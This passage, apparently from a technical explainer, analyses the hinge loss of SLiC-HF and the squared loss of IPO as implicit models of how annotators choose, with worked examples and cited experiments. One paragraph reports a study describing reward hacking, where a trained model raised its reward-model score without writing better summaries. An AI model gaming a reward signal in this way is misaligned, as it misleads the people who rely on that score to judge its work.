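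The cross-entropy term can make the size of the majority matter. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a and b, with λ = 0.1 and δ = 1. If the target t is b and 51% prefer a, the cross-entropy term outweighs the majority's preference, and b finishes ahead by the full margin. At 53%, a leads by 0.41, and from 54% upwards it leads by 1. If the target is a, its lead exceeds the margin once the majority is above about 97%, and reaches 2.2 at 99%. With these settings, the size of the majority matters only when it is very narrow or nearly unanimous.

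### The choice model that fits the hinge

The best-fit formula is a step function rather than a smooth curve. It assigns p = 0 to gaps below −δ, p = ½ to gaps inside the margin and p = 1 to gaps above δ. At a gap of exactly δ, any p from ½ to 1 fits. Every majority in the table that is neither even nor unanimous falls at a boundary between steps.

As a theory of choice, the staircase describes annotators who can't perceive differences smaller than δ. They choose either answer with equal probability when the difference is below δ, and always choose the better one when it is larger. Somebody comparing the weights of two parcels by hand may behave a little like this. If annotators did, their true scores would minimise the hinge loss, though other scores would too. But they would almost never split 70 to 30, since that requires a difference of exactly δ.

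The hinge also fails the likelihood test. With δ = 1, exp(−f(s)) + exp(−f(−s)) is 0.74 at a gap of 0, 1.14 at a gap of 1, and approaches 1 as the gap grows. Multiplying the loss by a positive constant can't fix this, because the sum would still be above 1 at the margin and still approach 1 as the gap grows.

### Annotators who answer "don't know"

Sollich (2002), in *Bayesian Methods for Support Vector Machines*, gives the hinge a likelihood by another route. He multiplies both exponentials by a constant small enough that they never sum to more than one. What is missing from the sum is the probability of a third outcome, "don't know", an idea he had introduced in 1999. For δ = 1 the constant is 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 0.88, which gives these probabilities:

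| Gap | Picks the better answer | Picks the worse answer | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.4% | 32.4% | 35.2% |
| 0.5 | 53.4% | 19.7% | 26.9% |
| 1 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| very large | 88.1% | 0% | 11.9% |

The top half of the table is believable, since people hesitate more over answers of similar quality. It is hard to see why people would behave as the bottom half describes. Nobody abstains at a gap of 1, but abstention rises again as the gap widens. When one answer is vastly better, 12% of annotators cannot decide. They are the same 12% who would have picked the worse answer at a gap of 1, and they never choose the better answer, however much it improves.

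Real raters sometimes decline to choose. Zhao and colleagues offered "No preference" as an option when comparing four sources of summaries, and report no preferred summary in 4% of cases. Liu and colleagues asked raters to choose among three systems that differed only in their training pairs. Between 21% and 32% of cases had no winner, which they attributed to raters liking all three equally. One model in the four-way comparison won 73% of the time, so the higher rates in the three-way comparison are consistent with more ties between closer answers. But both results come from majority votes among three raters, and neither study shows how abstention changes with the gap, so they don't support the second rise in Sollich's table.

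Sollich's model helps explain why the hinge treats a 51% majority the same as an overwhelming one. Under the model, 35% of annotators abstain at a gap of 0 and none abstain at a gap of 1. A preference dataset that contains only chosen/rejected pairs has no abstentions, which counts as evidence for a gap of 1. This evidence outweighs the poor fit to the votes themselves, even though the model predicts that 12% of votes go to the worse answer at that gap and the data have 49%.

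For the same reason, the hinge loss fits the wrong gap even when annotators follow Sollich's table exactly, if the dataset leaves out those who abstain. At a true gap of 0.5, 73% of the annotators who don't abstain pick the better answer, and the hinge loss fits a gap of 1.

One could instead divide each probability by the total for the two choices, which removes "don't know". This gives a valid choice model, with a logistic curve that is twice as steep inside the margin as outside it, but Sollich points out that its negative log-likelihood is no longer the hinge loss. He keeps the hinge loss by assuming a different process for generating the data. The process draws a set of scores and then the labels one by one. As soon as a "don't know" comes up, it discards everything, including the scores, and starts again. For preference data, this would mean that one annotator's hesitation over one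 pair discards the whole dataset and everyone's underlying preferences. Sollich wanted a principled way to tune SVMs without altering the classifier, which doesn't require the process to be realistic. *Model Selection for Support Vector Machine Classification* (Gold and Sollich, 2003) drops the normalisation altogether, because the simpler version had given promising results in tuning.

The abstention rates also depend on the scale of the loss, which the hinge does not fix. Doubling the loss does not move its minimum, but it raises the "don't know" share at a gap of 0 from 35% to 73% and lowers the share at very large gaps to 2%. In an SVM, the penalty on large weights fixes the scale. The log-ratio version of the hinge has no separate penalty, so the loss does not determine the abstention rates.

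### Is a majority enough?

In the 1970s the econometrician Charles Manski proposed the *maximum score estimator*, which finds scores that agree with as many of the recorded choices as possible. It assumes only that the majority in each pair prefers the answer with the higher score. The response curve doesn't have to be specified and may differ from pair to pair. Because this assumption is so weak, the method can recover only the order of freely scored answers, not the size of the gaps between them.

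This description seems to fit the hinge too, since the hinge is a convex substitute for counting disagreements. Bartlett and colleagues report that a classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest possible rate by no more than its average hinge loss exceeds the lowest possible hinge loss. As with Bayes consistency, this guarantee helps only if the model can set the gap for every pair freely, which scores don't allow.

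Suppose that annotators follow Bradley–Terry exactly when comparing three answers, a, b and c. If 60% prefer b to a and 70% prefer a to c, then 78% prefer b to c. Every majority agrees with the order b, a, c, which maximum score estimation and DPO would both recover. If the three pairs are equally common, minimizing the hinge loss instead gives a and b the same score, one margin above c.

This happens because three answers cannot all be exactly one margin apart. Suppose that a is one margin above c, and we raise b from level with a to above it. Each unit of increase lowers the loss on the pair a and b by 0.20, because 60% prefer b and 40% prefer a. But it also pushes b more than one margin above c, which adds 0.22 per unit because 22% prefer c to b. The total loss therefore rises, so the clear preference for b over c keeps b level with a, despite the weaker preference for b over a.

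Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, prove that this weakness is general. They study models that rank positive examples above negative ones. In their setting, when a pair contains one positive and one negative example, the odds that a given example is the positive one equal the ratio of the two examples' individual odds, which is the Bradley–Terry model. They show that minimising the hinge loss can fail to give the best ranking even with unlimited data. The logistic and exponential losses do not have this problem in their setting, and neither does the squared hinge loss, which has no sharp corner at the margin.

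Like Manski's method, the hinge loss assumes that the majority prefers the higher-scoring response, but it also assumes that the margin for each pair can be set without limiting the margins for other pairs.

### The four answers again

In the table of four answers from Azar and colleagues, the pairs compete more fiercely, because three of the answers form a cycle. With all six pairs equally common, the hinge loss is lowest at these scores:

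| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | δ | 0 | δ | 2δ |
| Bradley–Terry | −0.02 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.83 |

If the reference policy is uniform and δ = 1, the trained policy produces y4 53% of the time, y1 and y3 20% each, and y2 7%. The hinge loss and Bradley–Terry both correctly rank y4 first. But 75% of annotators prefer y3 to y1, whereas the hinge loss ties them and Bradley–Terry ranks y1 higher.

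The tie is stable. Raising y3 slightly would reduce the loss on its pair with y1 by 0.5 per unit. But y3 is already a full margin above y2, although 75% of annotators prefer y2, so the loss on that pair would rise by 0.75 per unit. The loss on the pair y3 and y4 would also rise. Lowering y3 does not help either, because the decrease in loss on the pair with y2 only cancels the increase on the pair with y1, and y4 would then be ahead of y3 by more than the margin.

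Maximum score estimation also leaves the order of y1 and y3 undecided, because two rankings tie for the best score: y4 > y3 > y1 > y2 and y4 > y1 > y2 > y3. Each contradicts one 75% majority from the cycle and agrees with the 99% majority for y1 over y2.

The size of that 99% majority also matters under the hinge loss. If only 80% of annotators preferred y1 to y2, the hinge would give y1, y2 and y3 the same score, and the 80% majority would have no effect on the order. Any majority from 88% to 99% gives the scores in the table. The size of a majority does not affect the hinge's result when a pair stands alone, but when pairs conflict, it determines which majorities the scores follow.

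### Probability as a measure of quality

The original SLiC-HF has a further problem, because it uses the log-probability of an answer as its score. A good answer can be improbable simply because it is long, or because it is one of many good ways of saying the same thing. *Length normalisation*, which divides the log-probability by the number of words or word pieces, would reduce the effect of length. *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper that breaks preference losses down into their components, lists SLiC-HF as not using it.

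Suppose two summaries are equally good, but one has ten more word pieces, each with a probability of one half. The long summary then starts with a log-probability 6.9 lower than the short one's. With δ = 1, a record in which the annotator chose the short summary has no effect on training, because the short summary already leads by more than the margin. A record in which the annotator chose the long summary has a loss of 7.9, and training on it raises the long summary's probability.

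Training still raises the long summary's probability relative to the short one's even if most annotators dislike the long summary. If 10% prefer it, the average loss is lowest when its log-probability is exactly 1 below the short one's. Reaching that point multiplies the ratio of its probability to the short one's by e^5.9, or about 365. Minimizing the hinge loss makes every losing answer about 37% as probable as the winner, including answers the model would hardly ever have written.

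With log-ratios this doesn't happen at the start of training, because every gap begins at zero. But raw log-probabilities, unlike log-ratios, guarantee that the model produces the majority's favourite more often than its rival if the hinge reaches its target.

Liu and colleagues trained both versions on the same human comparisons, starting from a 770-million-parameter T5 model. They then measured how often different judges preferred the model's answers to the texts used for fine-tuning:

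| Task and version | Reward model | Larger reward model | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, raw | 86.9% | 79.8% | 60.5% |
| Reddit summaries, log-ratio | 83.9% | 76.4% | 66.6% |
| Dialogue, raw | 36.0% | 27.6% | 15.7% |
| Dialogue, log-ratio | 49.6% | 37.2% | 22.9% |

On dialogue, the log-ratio version is better by every measure. On summaries, both reward models score the raw version higher, but PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google model prompted to act as judge, rates the log-ratio version higher. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its reward-model score without writing better summaries. That may be right, but the larger reward model agreed with the smaller one. Both were trained on the same human judgements, so they may share a bias, or PaLM 2 may have one of its own.

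The comparison also disadvantages the original SLiC-HF. Without the cross-entropy term, nothing in the raw hinge loss keeps the policy near the starting model, whereas the log-ratio version still includes the reference policy. And Liu and colleagues' default margin is 20 instead of 1, so the chosen answer has to become nearly 500 million times as probable as the rejected one before the loss reaches zero.

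### SLiC-HF on Reddit summaries

Zhao and colleagues tested two versions of SLiC-HF, also with a 770-million-parameter T5 model. SLiC-HF-direct applies the loss directly to the human comparisons. SLiC-HF-sample-rank first uses the comparisons to train an 11-billion-parameter judge, which is either a ranker that picks the better of two summaries or a reward model that rates a single summary as good or bad. The fine-tuned model then generates eight summaries of each post, and the judge's outputs are used to form the training pairs.

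In the results below, the win rate is the share of posts for which the ranker preferred the model's summary to the human-written one.

| Training | Words per summary | Ranker win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 23.6 | 45.0% |
| More fine-tuning, on the preferred summaries | 31.2 | 51.7% |
| SLiC-HF-direct | 41.0 | 82.9% |
| SLiC-HF-sample-rank with reward model | 38.4 | 82.4% |
| SLiC-HF-sample-rank with ranker | 38.0 | 86.2% |

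Imitating the preferred summaries barely helped, while learning from the contrast between preferred and rejected ones helped a great deal. So a loss that uses only which answer won can still improve a model a lot. The last row has an unfair advantage because the ranker that graded the summaries also labelled the training pairs. But people also favoured a model trained by sampling and ranking. On 100 posts, they chose it 73% of the time, against 13% for the human-written summary and 5% each for two fine-tuned models.

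The figure for SLiC-HF-direct comes from a checkpoint that Zhao and colleagues selected with the ranker. When they continued training, the loss fell, but the summaries kept getting longer without levelling off. They suspect the cause is the human comparison data, because other models wrote those summaries and the T5 model would not have produced them. The raw log-probability score could have the same effect, because summaries by other models are likely to be improbable under the T5 model, and the hinge raises the probability of such summaries even when only a minority prefers them. The experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations. Some of the extra length is probably what people wanted, since a model trained with RLHF on the same task wrote summaries averaging 33 words.

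### Moving the choice model into the ranker

Sampling and ranking changes the assumptions the hinge loss needs. The ranker learns to output "A" or "B". Liu and colleagues, who use a ranker of the same design, interpret the probability of "A" as the share of annotators who would prefer the first summary. The ranker is therefore itself a choice model, and a very flexible one. It doesn't assign scores to single answers, so it can represent a cycle of preferences.

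The hinge loss does not use these probabilities. Zhao and colleagues run a knockout tournament among the eight summaries and keep the winner and loser of each of the seven matches. A summary wins its match whether the ranker gives it a 51% chance or a 99% chance. The training data therefore omits the minority preference, and the hinge loss treats each result as unanimous.

Surprisingly, this fixes some of the hinge's faults. In the Bradley–Terry example above, a and b tied because of the 22% who preferred c to b. If an accurate ranker labels all three pairs by majority, b can score two margins above c without adding any loss, and the hinge recovers the order b, a, c. Each match in a knockout also eliminates one summary, so the results can't form a cycle, and some set of scores always satisfies every margin. However, the draw determines which of the weaker summaries meet. In a tournament among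 the four answers of Azar and colleagues, y4 would always win, but y1 and y3 might never meet.

Replacing the ranker with the reward model changes the choice model. Like other classifiers trained on single answers, the reward model estimates each summary's average win rate. On held-out human comparisons, it was right 71.3% of the time and the ranker 73.2%. In human evaluation, the model trained with the ranker beat the RLHF model 66% to 34%. The one trained with the reward model beat it 56% to 44%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhao and colleagues attribute the reward model's weaker results to noise from turning comparisons into ratings of single summaries. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on a two-point difference in accuracy and two separate evaluations.

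### How much does preference strength matter?

The hinge would lose nothing of value if the size of a majority had little to do with how much better an answer is. The same human evaluations suggest that it does have something to do with it, because the raters also scored each summary from 1 to 5:

| Comparison | Share of wins | Lead in average rating |
|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF with reward model over RLHF | 56% | 0.08 |
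| Fine-tuned T5 over an earlier fine-tuned model | 56% | 0.11 |
| SLiC-HF with ranker over RLHF | 66% | 0.24 |

The larger majority goes with the larger lead. Three comparisons between whole systems, only one of them statistically significant, are too few to estimate a response curve. But a loss that treats majorities of 56% and 66% alike would discard the difference between leads of 0.1 and 0.24.

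It is less clear whether keeping this information produces better models. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a dataset in which GPT-4 gave numerical scores to several answers per prompt. The usual practice is to pair the best answer with a random other one and discard the scores. The paper's two methods instead weight each answer according to its score, so a slightly worse answer counts for only slightly less. On a 7-billion-parameter model, they won 57% and 59% of comparisons against ordinary DPO. But DPO with three pairs per prompt instead of one won 58%, so most or all of the gain could have come from using more of the answers rather than from knowing how much better each one was.

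## IPO's squared loss: choice probability as a straight line

With IPO, the size of a majority affects the policy, which is mostly not the case with the hinge loss, but there is also a limit on how far a unanimous vote can move the policy. Azar and colleagues derived the loss by changing what training maximises, without proposing a model of how annotators choose. The loss still implies such a model, in which the probability of choosing an answer rises linearly with its score gap.

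### From win rates to a squared loss

The derivation starts from an objective that contains no rewards. Draw an answer y from the policy π and a competitor y′ from the comparison distribution μ. The aim is to find the policy that maximises

average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) − τ × KL divergence between π and π_ref

Ψ can be any function that never decreases. It sets how much a given chance of winning is worth.

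If Ψ is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and annotators follow Bradley–Terry, then Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) equals r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over competitors leaves r(y) minus a constant, so the objective is the same as RLHF's. The log-odds give much more weight to gains near certainty than to gains near 50%. Going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, while going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, so DPO has no finite optimum when one group of answers never loses to the rest. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) reports that this happens in 79 of the 1,399 sets of preferences it examined from OpenAI's CoVal dataset.

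IPO takes Ψ(p) = p, the identity function that gives the method its name. Every percentage point is now worth the same, and an answer's reward is simply its average win rate:

w(y) = sum over y′ of μ(y′) × p(y ≻ y′)

An answer beats itself half the time. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same formula as its definition of a normalised Borda score. The exact solution from the DPO derivation still applies, with w in place of r and τ in place of β, so the gap between two answers should be

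s = (w(a) − w(b)) / τ

One could train towards this target directly by penalising the squared distance from it, but nobody knows the win rates in advance. Azar and colleagues replace them with the recorded outcome, I, which is 1 if a won and 0 if b won. The population loss becomes the average of

(s − I/τ)²

Replacing w(a) − w(b) with I changes the loss only by a constant, even though I averages to p(a ≻ b) for any single pair. This holds because s is a difference between two scores and both answers are drawn independently from the same distribution. When the square is multiplied out, the only term involving both the outcomes and the scores is their product. Summing that product over all competitors gives each answer's score multiplied by 2w(y) − 1, and using the true win rates gives the same sum.

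Each record then enters the loss twice, once in each order. With the winner first, the term is (s − 1/τ)². With the loser first, the gap is −s and the outcome is 0, so the term is s². Their average is

(s − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²)

and dropping the constant leaves IPO's formula. The margin 1/(2τ) is the midpoint between the two targets, 1/τ and 0.

Azar and colleagues illustrate the result with two answers, y1 and y2, where everybody prefers y1 and the reference policy is uniform. If both answers are equally common in the comparisons, the win rates are ¾ for y1 and ¼ for y2. Even though the preference is unanimous, τ still controls how far the trained policy moves from the reference. The trained policy produces y1 with probability σ(1/(2τ)), which is 51% for τ = 10, 62% for τ = 1 and 99.3% for τ = 0.1.

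The same limit can leave the preferred answer less probable than the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO adds its margin to the reference policy's existing log-probability gap between the two answers, so the margin has to be large enough to overcome the reference policy's errors. With τ = 0.1 the margin is 5, which can reverse a ratio of up to 148 to 1 against the preferred answer. The longer summary in the SLiC example starts 6.9 behind in log-probability, so it would still be 1.9 behind after IPO had fitted a unanimous vote in its favour.

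### In what sense IPO needs no Bradley–Terry model

The derivation never expresses a choice probability as a function of scores. Any table of preferences, even one with cycles, has average win rates, so IPO's objective always has a solution. This is what people mean when they say that IPO does not assume Bradley–Terry. For instance, *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) builds on IPO for this reason, to train a policy under safety constraints without assuming any structure in people's preferences.

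That freedom applies only to the objective, though. A trained policy still gives each answer one score, so it can't express a cycle. The choice of the identity function also has consequences when annotators want different things, because it makes winning over one annotator in a hundred worth the same whether the others are evenly split or nearly unanimous. The reward is a win rate, so it depends on which other answers an answer is compared with, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward depends only on the answer itself.

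There are two ways to read IPO. One can take the win rate as the goal, which IPO reaches for any annotators. One can also read the trained gaps as a description of how annotators choose between particular answers, as people do with DPO's gaps. The second reading requires a response curve, which the tests can supply.

### The best-fit curve

IPO's loss, (s − 1/(2τ))², has slope 2s − 1/τ at s and −2s − 1/τ at −s. Putting these into the best-fit formula gives

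p = ½ + τs

This is a straight line that reaches 100% at a gap of 1/(2τ) and 0% at −1/(2τ). Outside that range, it gives no valid probability. Solving for the gap gives the best gap for a single pair, (p − ½)/τ. The table below compares this gap with DPO's, using β = 1 and τ = ¼ so that the two probability curves are equally steep at a gap of zero.

| Annotators who prefer a | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
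| 51% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.96 |
| 100% | no finite gap | 2.00 |

DPO and IPO differ little for majorities up to about 80%. They diverge when preferences are nearly unanimous, where DPO's target keeps rising and IPO's has almost reached its limit.

Annotators would follow the line exactly if they judged each answer separately as acceptable or not, chose the acceptable one when only one passed, and otherwise tossed a coin. Suppose a passes 90% of the time and b passes 30% of the time. Then a alone passes in 63% of cases, b alone passes in 3%, and annotators toss a coin in the other 34%. So a wins 80% of the time, which is ½ plus half the difference between the two pass rates. This seems a fair description of someone checking whether answers to a factual question are right, but it is a poor description of someone choosing between two decent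 summaries, where both would pass and one might still be clearly better.

### The likelihood test

IPO fails the likelihood test worse than the hinge does. With a margin of 1, exp(−f(s)) + exp(−f(−s)) is 0.74 at a gap of 0, 1.02 at a gap of 1 and 0.37 at a gap of 2, then falls towards 0 as the gap grows further. Multiplying the loss by a positive constant doesn't help, because the sum would still approach 0 at large gaps but not at a gap of 0.

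In the graded model of Bareilles and colleagues, which has normally distributed noise, IPO amounts to recording a strength of exactly 1/(2τ) for everyone who chose a and −1/(2τ) for everyone who chose b. A squared loss fits the average of these strengths. If 80% chose a, the average is (0.8 − 0.2)/(2τ) = 0.6/(2τ). The straight line arises because this average is a linear function of the share who chose a. Econometricians use the same method in the linear probability model, which fits a line to outcomes that are all 0 or 1.

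The normal distribution describes such data badly because it assumes the same amount of noise at every gap, whereas the spread of plus and minus ones is greatest at an even split and shrinks to zero as the vote becomes unanimous. IPO also treats the sign of the preference as if it were the measured strength. A more natural model is that the annotator feels a strength of preference, with normal noise, and the record keeps only its sign. The choice probabilities then follow the cumulative normal curve, and the matching likelihood gives the Thurstone–Mosteller loss.

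### Gaps that are right but too large

*DPO Unchained* includes IPO in a table that pairs preference losses with choice models. The curve it gives for IPO is a clipped line,

F(s) = max(0, min((1 + τs)/2, 1))

which stays at 0% or 100% after reaching it. Here the line reaches 100% at a gap of 1/τ and not at 1/(2τ), so this τ must be twice IPO's for the two lines to coincide, even though the loss printed in the same row has IPO's margin. The more important difference is in the loss itself. The version in the table is zero at every gap beyond the margin. IPO's real loss climbs again, and if the chosen answer is already ahead by more than 1/(2τ), training on the record pulls it back.

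IPO's loss rises again once the gap s passes the margin 1/(2τ), which is perverse from the point of view of classification, since the policy already has the order right. *DPO Unchained* links losses that rise again to optimisation problems long known in supervised learning. But in IPO, the rising half of the parabola limits how far the policy can drift. A squared hinge, max(0, 1/(2τ) − s)², is the same as IPO's loss up to the margin and zero after it. For a single pair on which annotators disagree, the two losses have the same best gap. When the vote is unanimous, the squared hinge accepts any gap from the margin upwards, so it doesn't limit drift. In a dataset with one judgement per pair, every pair looks unanimous. The rising half is what remains of the drift penalty in the objective from which IPO was derived.

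IPO's squared loss can shrink a preferred answer's lead when pairs share answers. Suppose annotators prefer a to b and b to c. IPO can satisfy both records by putting a two margins ahead of c. Now add a record in which somebody compares a with c directly and prefers a. The loss on this record is lowest when a leads c by one margin, so it pulls them together, and the best compromise puts a one and a third margins ahead of c. The new record cuts a's lead by a third even though it favours a. Bareilles and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, adding a clear preference for one answer over another never shrinks the first answer's lead, but they name IPO as one of the losses their theorem does not cover.

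Azar and colleagues used these three records as one of their test cases, with three answers and a uniform reference policy. They trained each policy for 18,000 steps with each of ten random seeds. DPO put all its probability on answer a at every value of τ. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy when τ was larger. Solving for IPO's exact optimum gives a, b and c probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23% with τ = 1, and 96%, 3% and 0.1% with τ = 0.1.

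### Strong preferences do not fit in a chain

As a choice model, the straight line soon predicts impossible probabilities. If 80% of annotators prefer a to b and 80% prefer b to c, each majority is 30 points above an even split. These gaps add up, so the line predicts that 50 + 30 + 30 = 110% prefer a to c. For the pass-or-fail annotators described above, an 80% majority requires a 60-point difference in pass rates. Two such differences would total 120 points, but pass rates can differ by at most 100.

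With three evenly spaced answers, a straight line allows a majority of at most 75% between neighbours. With eleven, the maximum is 55%. The logistic and normal curves have no such limit because they flatten out as they approach 100%.

When no set of scores fits every preference to the line, IPO makes the gap between two answers' scores equal to the difference in their average win rates, divided by τ. Suppose that 80% of annotators prefer a to b, 80% prefer b to c and 95% prefer a to c, and that all three answers are equally common. The win rates are then .75, .50 and .25, and the line converts the trained gaps to preferences of 75%, 75% and 100%, each five points off. With majorities of 90%, 90% and 99%, the line gives about 80%, 80% and 109%. A probability can't exceed 100%, but this does no harm to the policy, which needs only a score for each answer. Since two win rates always differ by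 less than 1, the gap stays below 1/τ, which is twice the margin.

### IPO on the four-answer table

IPO ranks y4 first among the four answers that Bradley–Terry cannot fit, because y4 has the highest average win rate when all four are equally common in the comparisons. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the trained policy produces y4 78% of the time, y1 12%, y3 6% and y2 4%.

As a description of the annotators, though, the line does no better than the logistic curve:

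| Choice | Annotators | IPO's line | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 over y2 | 99% | 62% | 63% |
| y2 over y3 | 75% | 44% | 43% |
| y3 over y1 | 75% | 44% | 44% |
| y4 over y1 | 75% | 69% | 70% |
| y4 over y2 | 75% | 81% | 80% |
| y4 over y3 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The two fits differ by at most about a point, and they get the same two favourites wrong. This agreement makes it even harder to explain why only DPO picked y1 in the original experiment.

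The match between predicted and observed wins at the Bradley–Terry optimum, which Holliday and colleagues trace to a 1957 result by Ford, shows why y1 can't come first. For an answer with score r, the predicted wins against the whole pool are

G(r) = σ(r − r₁) + σ(r − r₂) + σ(r − r₃) + σ(r − r₄)

where one of the terms is the answer's half-win against itself. G is the same function for all four answers and it rises with r. The observed totals, also counting half a win against oneself, are 1.99 for y1 and 2.75 for y4. Since G(r₄) is larger than G(r₁), r₄ must be larger than r₁. With τ = 0.1, y4's lead of 0.85 in reward becomes a gap of 8.5, and exact DPO would produce y4 more than 99.9% of the time.

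The argument still works if some answers are more common than others. We weight each term of G by the comparison distribution, and G(r) must then equal the answer's average win rate. If both answers in a pair are drawn independently from one distribution and DPO has a finite optimum, DPO and IPO put the scores in the same order and differ only in how far apart they place them. The identity function therefore can't explain why the two methods chose different answers.

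Stopping DPO early doesn't explain the result either. Gradient descent on the full table, in small steps, raises y4 fastest from the start. For y1 to overtake y4, their scores would first have to be equal, and at that point y4's would be rising faster. The most likely cause is still the sample of pairs. The two losses can disagree when coverage is uneven, for much the reason that Azar and colleagues give. Suppose annotators compare four other answers in only three pairs: 99% prefer a to b, 75% prefer c to b, and 75% prefer d to c. DPO places a 4.60 above b and d only 2.20 above b, so a comes first. IPO places a .49/τ above b and d .50/τ above b, so d comes first. DPO gives the 99% majority more weight than the two 75% majorities combined, whereas IPO adds up percentage points above an even split, and the two 75% majorities have 50 of these to the 99% majority's 49.

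### The competition decides the winner

Suppose y2 makes up 70% of the answers in the comparisons and each of the other three makes up 10%. The annotators' preferences have not changed, but the win rates are now .793 for y1, .725 for y4, .451 for y2 and .325 for y3. IPO ranks y1 first, even though three quarters of annotators prefer y4 to y1. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the policy's probability of choosing y1 rises from 12% to 65%.

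If the other three answers remain equally common, y1 overtakes y4 once y2 makes up more than 58% of the pool. Five copies of y2 were enough to put y1 first in the earlier example because they made up 62.5% of a pool of eight.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that no single comparison distribution μ makes IPO put the Condorcet winner first for every table of preferences that has one. *Condorcet winner* is the standard term in voting theory for an answer that wins a majority against every rival, as y4 does. For each such table, some μ does make IPO put the winner first, but choosing it requires knowing the preferences that the comparisons are meant to discover. The paper suggests estimating the preferences as the data come in, and leaves the method to future work.

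Even without a cycle, the choice of μ can severely distort IPO's ranking. Chen and colleagues construct preferences in which every majority agrees with a single ranking, but a suitable μ can move the best answer to any position except the last. IPO never reverses the order, whatever μ is, under a stronger condition that they call strong transitivity. This condition requires that if i ranks above j and j above k, the majority for i over k is at least as large as the majorities for i over j and j over k. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller annotators both satisfy it, so IPO's ranking can depend on μ only when preferences fit neither model.

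Even when the condition holds, the sizes of the gaps depend on how often each answer is sampled. The three answers with majorities of 80%, 80% and 95% satisfy the condition. If 60% of the sampled answers are a, 30% are b and 10% are c, the gap between a and b is 0.285/τ. Swapping the shares of a and c reduces it to 0.21/τ, because weak competitors usually lose to both a and b and so do little to separate them. Chen and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the preferences, shifting the comparisons towards better answers always widens the gap between two answers. They show that this condition holds among the good answers when a few of them compete with a long tail of poor ones. The resulting policy distinguishes better among good answers but is less varied.

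This matters most when developers train in rounds and let the latest policy write the next batch of answers, because μ then changes with the policy. Wei and colleagues cite a result by Calandriello and colleagues that minimising IPO's loss on such data amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium by self-play, in which the policy is the best reply to itself after counting the drift penalty. That removes the need to choose a fixed μ, but repeated training may not reach the equilibrium. If three answers beat each other in a circle with majorities of 75%, the reference policy is fixed and uniform, and all comparisons are drawn from the current policy, then by the formula of Chen and colleagues, repeated IPO converges only if τ is above roughly 0.14. With τ = 0.1, the policy keeps shifting towards whichever answer beats its current most likely one.

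Without cycles, the policy can instead lose variety. If preferences are strongly transitive with a clear order, and each round also adopts the previous policy as its reference, training eventually puts all the probability on the top answer. Chen and colleagues simulated both problems on 118 cyclic and 4,924 strongly transitive tables made from NVIDIA's HelpSteer ratings. Larger updates increased oscillation on the cyclic tables and reduced variety on the transitive ones. The cycles are partly artificial, because each pair of answers was compared on a single randomly chosen quality, such as correctness or verbosity. This can produce a cycle that no annotator expressed, so the 118 tables can't be used to estimate how common cycles are.

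### Answers that nobody compared

*Distortion of AI Alignment* bounds the error from estimating an answer's win rate as the share of its comparisons that it won. The bound grows without limit as the least common answer becomes rarer. If an answer never appears in the comparisons, IPO's loss contains no information about it.

In an example from Azar and colleagues' appendix, the reference policy is uniform over three answers, but annotators compare only y1 and y2. The loss then fixes only the ratio of y1's probability to y2's, at exp((p − ½)/τ). If everyone prefers y1 and τ = 1, the ratio is 1.65. A policy that produces y1, y2 and y3 about 62%, 38% and 0% of the time minimizes the loss, and so does one that produces them about 6%, 4% and 90% of the time. IPO's original objective does have a single best policy, but finding it requires knowing how often annotators would prefer y3 to each of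 the others, and they never compared them. This is why the proof that IPO has a unique optimum assumes that the comparisons cover the same answers as the reference policy.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) sharpens the example with a reference policy that gives y3 zero probability as well. Any policy that produces y3 has then drifted infinitely far from the reference, yet can still minimise IPO's loss exactly. (The paper gives the ratio of y1 to y2 as exp(p/τ) because it leaves out the pair in reverse order, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.) RLHF avoids this failure because it measures drift on answers the policy produces, while IPO measures it only on answers in the dataset. A real language model gives almost every text some small probability, so the drift would be large rather than infinite.

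The dataset printed for one of the bandit experiments in the original paper can't produce the reported result, which seems to illustrate the same gap. Azar and colleagues report that when an answer never won, DPO drives its probability to zero, while IPO lowers it gradually as τ falls. The dataset they print has two records, one where a beats b and one where b beats a. The third answer, c, doesn't appear, so neither loss would change its score. The result makes sense if the data also included a defeat for c. If b had beaten c once, IPO would place c one margin below the other two, giving it a probability of 23% with τ = 1 and 0.3% with τ = 0.1.

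In these examples, every answer has its own free score. A neural network shares its parameters across answers, so training on y1 and y2 also changes the score of y3, which can help or hurt. Song and colleagues simulated this for DPO. When 16 features described 100 answers and the comparisons covered half of them, the best answer gained probability although no annotator had seen it. When there were 500 unrelated answers and the comparisons again covered half, the unseen answers gained probability on average although nothing in the data favoured them.

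Their remedy is to sample answers from the policy during training and penalise drift on those too, which requires no new human judgements. They tested it with DPO's loss on the Reddit summaries. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the KL divergence from the reference policy fell from 69 to 49, and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44% to 51%. The extra penalty doesn't depend on the form of the preference loss, so one could add it to IPO too.

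## KTO's value function: a theory of utility used on approval labels

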